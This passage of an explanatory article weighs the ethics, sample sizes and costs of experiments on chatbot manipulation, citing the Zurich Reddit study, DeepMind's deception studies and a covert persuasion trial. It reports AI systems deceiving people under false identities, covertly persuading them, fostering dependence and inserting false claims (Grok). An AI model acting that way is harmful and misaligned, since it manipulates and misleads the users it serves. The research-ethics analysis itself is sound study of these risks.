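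The team also had a system that alerted it immediately to sensitive or unsafe conversations. In the earlier test about social media, the chatbot was instructed to stop advocating if someone expressed distress.

Akbulut and colleagues deceived their participants more actively, by presenting invented charities, investment funds and supplements as real. The deception also protected participants, since nobody could lose savings in a fund or fall ill from a supplement that didn't exist. The review committee belonged to Google DeepMind, but independent academics chaired it. After the study, participants watched a video, read an explanation and had to take a quiz on it.

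| | Zurich | Google DeepMind | Velez and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did people know they were in a study? | No | Yes | Yes |
| What did researchers hide? | The AI, its false identities and the profiling | The model's goal and the invented products and charities | The instructions to argue about basic income |
| Who reviewed it? | Faculty committee, whose advice the team didn't follow | Company committee with independent chairs | Two university boards, which deemed it exempt |
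| What did people learn afterwards? | Moderators announced it to the forum | Video, text and compulsory quiz | The paper describes no debriefing |

A debriefing can correct false beliefs as well as explain the deception. In the conspiracy experiments, Costello and colleagues found that later corrections could reverse the effect of a chatbot that had promoted a false theory. But to correct everyone they misled, researchers have to be able to reach them. The Zurich team's comments were public, so other visitors may have read them without ever seeing the moderators' announcement.

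Asking for consent also creates problems for researchers. Velez's team sent invitations to 4.97 million registered voters and ended up with 3,160 participants, about one for every 1,570 invitations. Of the participants, 83% had voted in 2024 and 52% were registered Democrats, compared with 73% and 43% of those invited. A warning about persuasive information may also have made participants more wary. The Zurich team avoided these problems by not asking for consent, but a more realistic sample doesn't give researchers the right to use people without their agreement.

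### Harms that researchers may not cause

Even with full consent, an experiment can't set out to ruin someone's finances or mental health. Akbulut and colleagues cite the Belmont Report, a 1979 US statement of research ethics, to explain why they measured only mild outcomes. They used staking part of a £1 bonus on invented funds as a stand-in for a bad financial decision. Bean and colleagues used written cases in their medical study to limit the risk.

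Experiments with these stand-ins could exaggerate the danger, because people may be careless with £1 but cautious with their savings. They could also understate it, because someone who is frightened and in pain may follow bad advice that a calm participant would question.

The people most at risk are the least likely to take part. Someone in a mental health crisis may not sign up for a survey, and an ethics committee would have good reason to keep them away from a manipulative chatbot. Bean and colleagues suggest testing chatbots on written cases first, then moving those that do well on to increasingly realistic tests. This would protect participants from the worst systems, but it wouldn't justify deliberately testing a harmful one on people in danger.

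Simulating users lets researchers study manipulation without manipulating real people. *CogManip* used GPT-4o to play the user in its study of deception, emotional coercion and the exploitation of psychological weaknesses. One scenario involves a person close to retirement who knows little about finance and can't afford to lose any of their pension. In a further test, the researchers told the chatbot to pursue goals such as steering the user to a particular option or making them more dependent, which would be hard to defend if the user were a real pensioner.

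This is a strong case for using simulation to find out what a model will do, but a much weaker one for using it to find out how the model affects people. *CogManip* acknowledges that its simulated users may lack the unpredictable emotions, irrationality and resistance of real people.

The benchmark also scored how well the simulated users resisted manipulation. Across 65 averages, one for each model in each type of scenario, resistance had a correlation of −0.89 with the total manipulation score. Because versions of GPT-4o both played the users and judged the conversations, this correlation may largely reflect how one model represents manipulation, rather than show that more manipulation does more harm. The DeepMind experiments found no such consistent link in people.

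Skipping tests with people is also an ethical problem, because an untested chatbot can harm the public after release. Bean and colleagues cite a survey in which one in six American adults, or more than 40 million people, said they asked chatbots for health information at least once a month. Suppose a new chatbot led one in ten users to choose worse care. An experiment with 400 people in each group would probably detect this, and about 40 participants would give a worse answer about an imaginary patient. If the developer released the chatbot to 40 million people without testing it, 4 million would make a worse decision about their own health.

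Those users would have no control group, no debriefing and no ethics committee. In May 2025, the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into unrelated conversations, and its users hadn't agreed to an experiment either. Testing can also delay a product that would have helped people, so the case for testing is strongest where a mistake would be serious or hard to reverse.

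### How many people a study needs

The number of participants a study needs depends mostly on the size of the effect it is meant to detect. Researchers usually aim for 80% statistical power, which means an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it exists.

Suppose an experiment has two groups of *n* people, and the outcome has a standard deviation of 1. The standard error of the difference between the groups, meaning how much it typically varies by chance, is √(2/*n*). For 80% power, the true effect *d* has to be about 2.8 standard errors. The result must exceed 1.96 standard errors to be significant in the usual two-sided test, and the other 0.84 ensures that it does so 80% of the time. Setting *d* equal to 2.8 × √(2/*n*) and solving for *n* gives:

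people per group = 15.7 / *d*²

| Effect found in earlier studies | Size | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy chatbots on depression | 0.40 | 98 |
| One overt conversation about basic income | 0.36 | 121 |
| Three weeks of flattery on social satisfaction | 0.20 | 393 |
| Social media arguments, three weeks later | 0.10 | 1,570 |
| Eight weeks of covert arguments about basic income | 0.034 | about 13,600 |

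Realistic studies are expensive because some participants may never encounter the behaviour that the researchers want to study. If only half of them do, the average effect halves and the study needs four times as many people to detect it.

The formula also shows why a large study of the general public can't make up for leaving out vulnerable people. Suppose a chatbot lowers well-being by a full standard deviation in 1% of users and has no effect on the rest. The average effect is 0.01 standard deviations, so an experiment on ordinary users would need 157,000 people per group. A study of only the vulnerable 1% would need about 16 per group, but an ethics committee would have the most reason to refuse it.

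Measuring participants' attitudes beforehand can greatly reduce the number of participants a study needs. Velez and colleagues had up to six earlier measures of each person's views on basic income. Someone who has supported the policy for weeks will probably support it next week too, and the analysis can remove this predictable part of their answer. The rest varies much less, so a small effect is easier to detect.

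The experiment ended with 1,154 people in the covert group and 1,412 in the comparison group. If the outcome had a standard deviation of 1, the standard error without the earlier measures would have been about √(1/1,154 + 1/1,412), or 0.040. The actual standard error was 0.018. The required sample is proportional to the square of the standard error, so it fell by about four fifths, from 13,600 people per group to about 2,800.

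The experiment was still smaller than that, and its one-sided test had only about a 60% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it found. Earlier measures also help less when the outcome is a new decision, such as whether to donate to an unfamiliar charity, because no previous answer predicts it well.

### Pay, staff and delay

Paying participants can be cheap for a short study. Bean and colleagues paid each participant £2.25, or about £2,900 for all 1,298. In the covert persuasion experiment, a participant could earn up to about $56 during the eight weeks: $4 for each week with at least ten conversations, $2 for each weekly survey and $10 for the final one. The total for all 3,160 participants was at most $177,000, not counting payments in the first four weeks.

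At the same rates, two groups of 2,800 would cost up to about $314,000, and two groups of 13,600 about $1.5 million. Recruitment might be a bigger obstacle than money. At Velez's response rate, finding 27,200 participants would take about 43 million invitations, but the voter files for the three states had usable email addresses for only 12.1 million people.

Experts cost more than ordinary participants. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) offered cash bonuses of £1,000 in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, an earlier version of their study with debaters and canvassers. They also ran a separate four-round tournament to find persuasive members of the public and gave experts hours of live practice. A developer can avoid these expenses if the only question is whether a new model is more persuasive than the last one.

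Researchers publish participants' pay more often than the cost of staff and software, but their methods show some of the work involved. Bean's team needed seven doctors to prepare ten cases and ran three pilot studies. When the chatbots stopped responding during data collection, the team had to replace 98 participants, whom it still paid. Velez's team built a complete chatbot service, with a system for handling dangerous conversations, and tested its models on 1,000 other people before launch. These costs don't shrink much in a smaller study.

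Delay can make the results less useful. Bean's team collected its data in less than eight weeks, finishing in October 2024, and submitted the paper almost seven months later. The paper was published after another nine months, in February 2026, when the models were already out of date.

Publication can be much faster. Velez and colleagues dated their paper 25 November 2026, less than two months after they received their last survey answers on 1 October. A developer testing its own model doesn't have to wait for a journal. But an experiment on what a month of use does to someone takes at least a month, however much money or staff the researchers have.

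### Other countries and AI-written answers

Results from one country may not hold in another. In the DeepMind experiments, Indian participants responded differently from the others, but Americans and Britons also differed from each other. In the policy study, for example, Americans were more likely than Britons to strengthen their beliefs and to donate.

Adding a country to a study involves adapting its content as well as translating the questionnaire. Akbulut and colleagues chose three policies for each country, including a reform of farm subsidies in India, and adapted the charities and payments. They thank 15 people for help collecting data in India and one for help in the US and UK.

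The study averaged about 3,370 participants per country, whom the team divided among three subjects and three conditions. That left about 370 people per group, enough to reliably detect a difference of around ten percentage points on a yes-or-no outcome. A developer with users in 50 countries can't realistically repeat this in all of them. It could choose a few that differ in language, income and familiarity with AI, and treat the results as uncertain elsewhere.

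Participants in online studies can also have a chatbot write their answers. If it writes their side of the conversation too, an experiment with people partly becomes a simulation, and reading the text may not reveal this. In the draft that iAfrica describes, the Zurich team wrote that ChangeMyView users never raised concerns that AI had written the team's comments, though some may have suspected it without saying so.

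The damage depends on how the AI answers. If 10% of participants submit AI answers unrelated to the experiment, the measured effect shrinks by 10% and the study needs about 23% more people. Answers from a model that reacts to the chatbot are worse, because simulated people are too easy to persuade. In the environmental experiment by Doudkin and colleagues, intention to act rose by 0.007 in real people and 0.107 in simulated ones. If simulated people had made up 5% of the human sample, the average increase would have been 0.012, about 70% too high.

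Velez's team recruited known voters and sent each one a single-use code, which makes it hard for one person to create many accounts. A real voter could still paste the questions into a chatbot. In the DeepMind experiments, the ban on leaving the browser window also made copying answers from another chatbot less convenient. Neither measure stops someone from using a second device.

### Cheaper ways to test with people

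Shared platforms would save each team from building its own software. The DeepMind researchers ran their experiments on Deliberate Lab, a platform with publicly available code for live studies of people and AI. They also published their testing protocols and materials, so another team could run the same experiment on a different model. Using the same questions would also make the results easier to compare.

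A standing panel, a group of people who agree to take part in repeated studies, would spread the cost of recruitment. The covert persuasion experiment partly took this approach. Velez and colleagues first tested arguments about social media on the 4,423 people they had enrolled, then recruited participants for the basic income experiment from the same group. They assigned people at random, independently each time, so any lasting effect of the first test was spread evenly across the groups in the second.

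A panel also builds up the earlier measurements that reduced the required sample by four fifths. But its members gradually become less like ordinary users, because they learn what researchers tend to ask and those who dislike the chatbot may drop out. Replacing some members regularly would help, but the panel would lose their earlier answers.

Developers can also save money by retesting only when something important changes, such as the underlying model, its instructions about emotional topics or its ability to remember users. They can then compare the new version directly with the old one. Detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations this way takes 1,570 people per version, or 3,140 in total. If researchers ran a separate experiment on each version, with its own control group, and compared the two effects, they would need about 12,600 people.

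The direct comparison can't show whether either version is better for people than no chatbot. A developer therefore still needs to include a control group from time to time, especially for a product whose effects nobody has measured.
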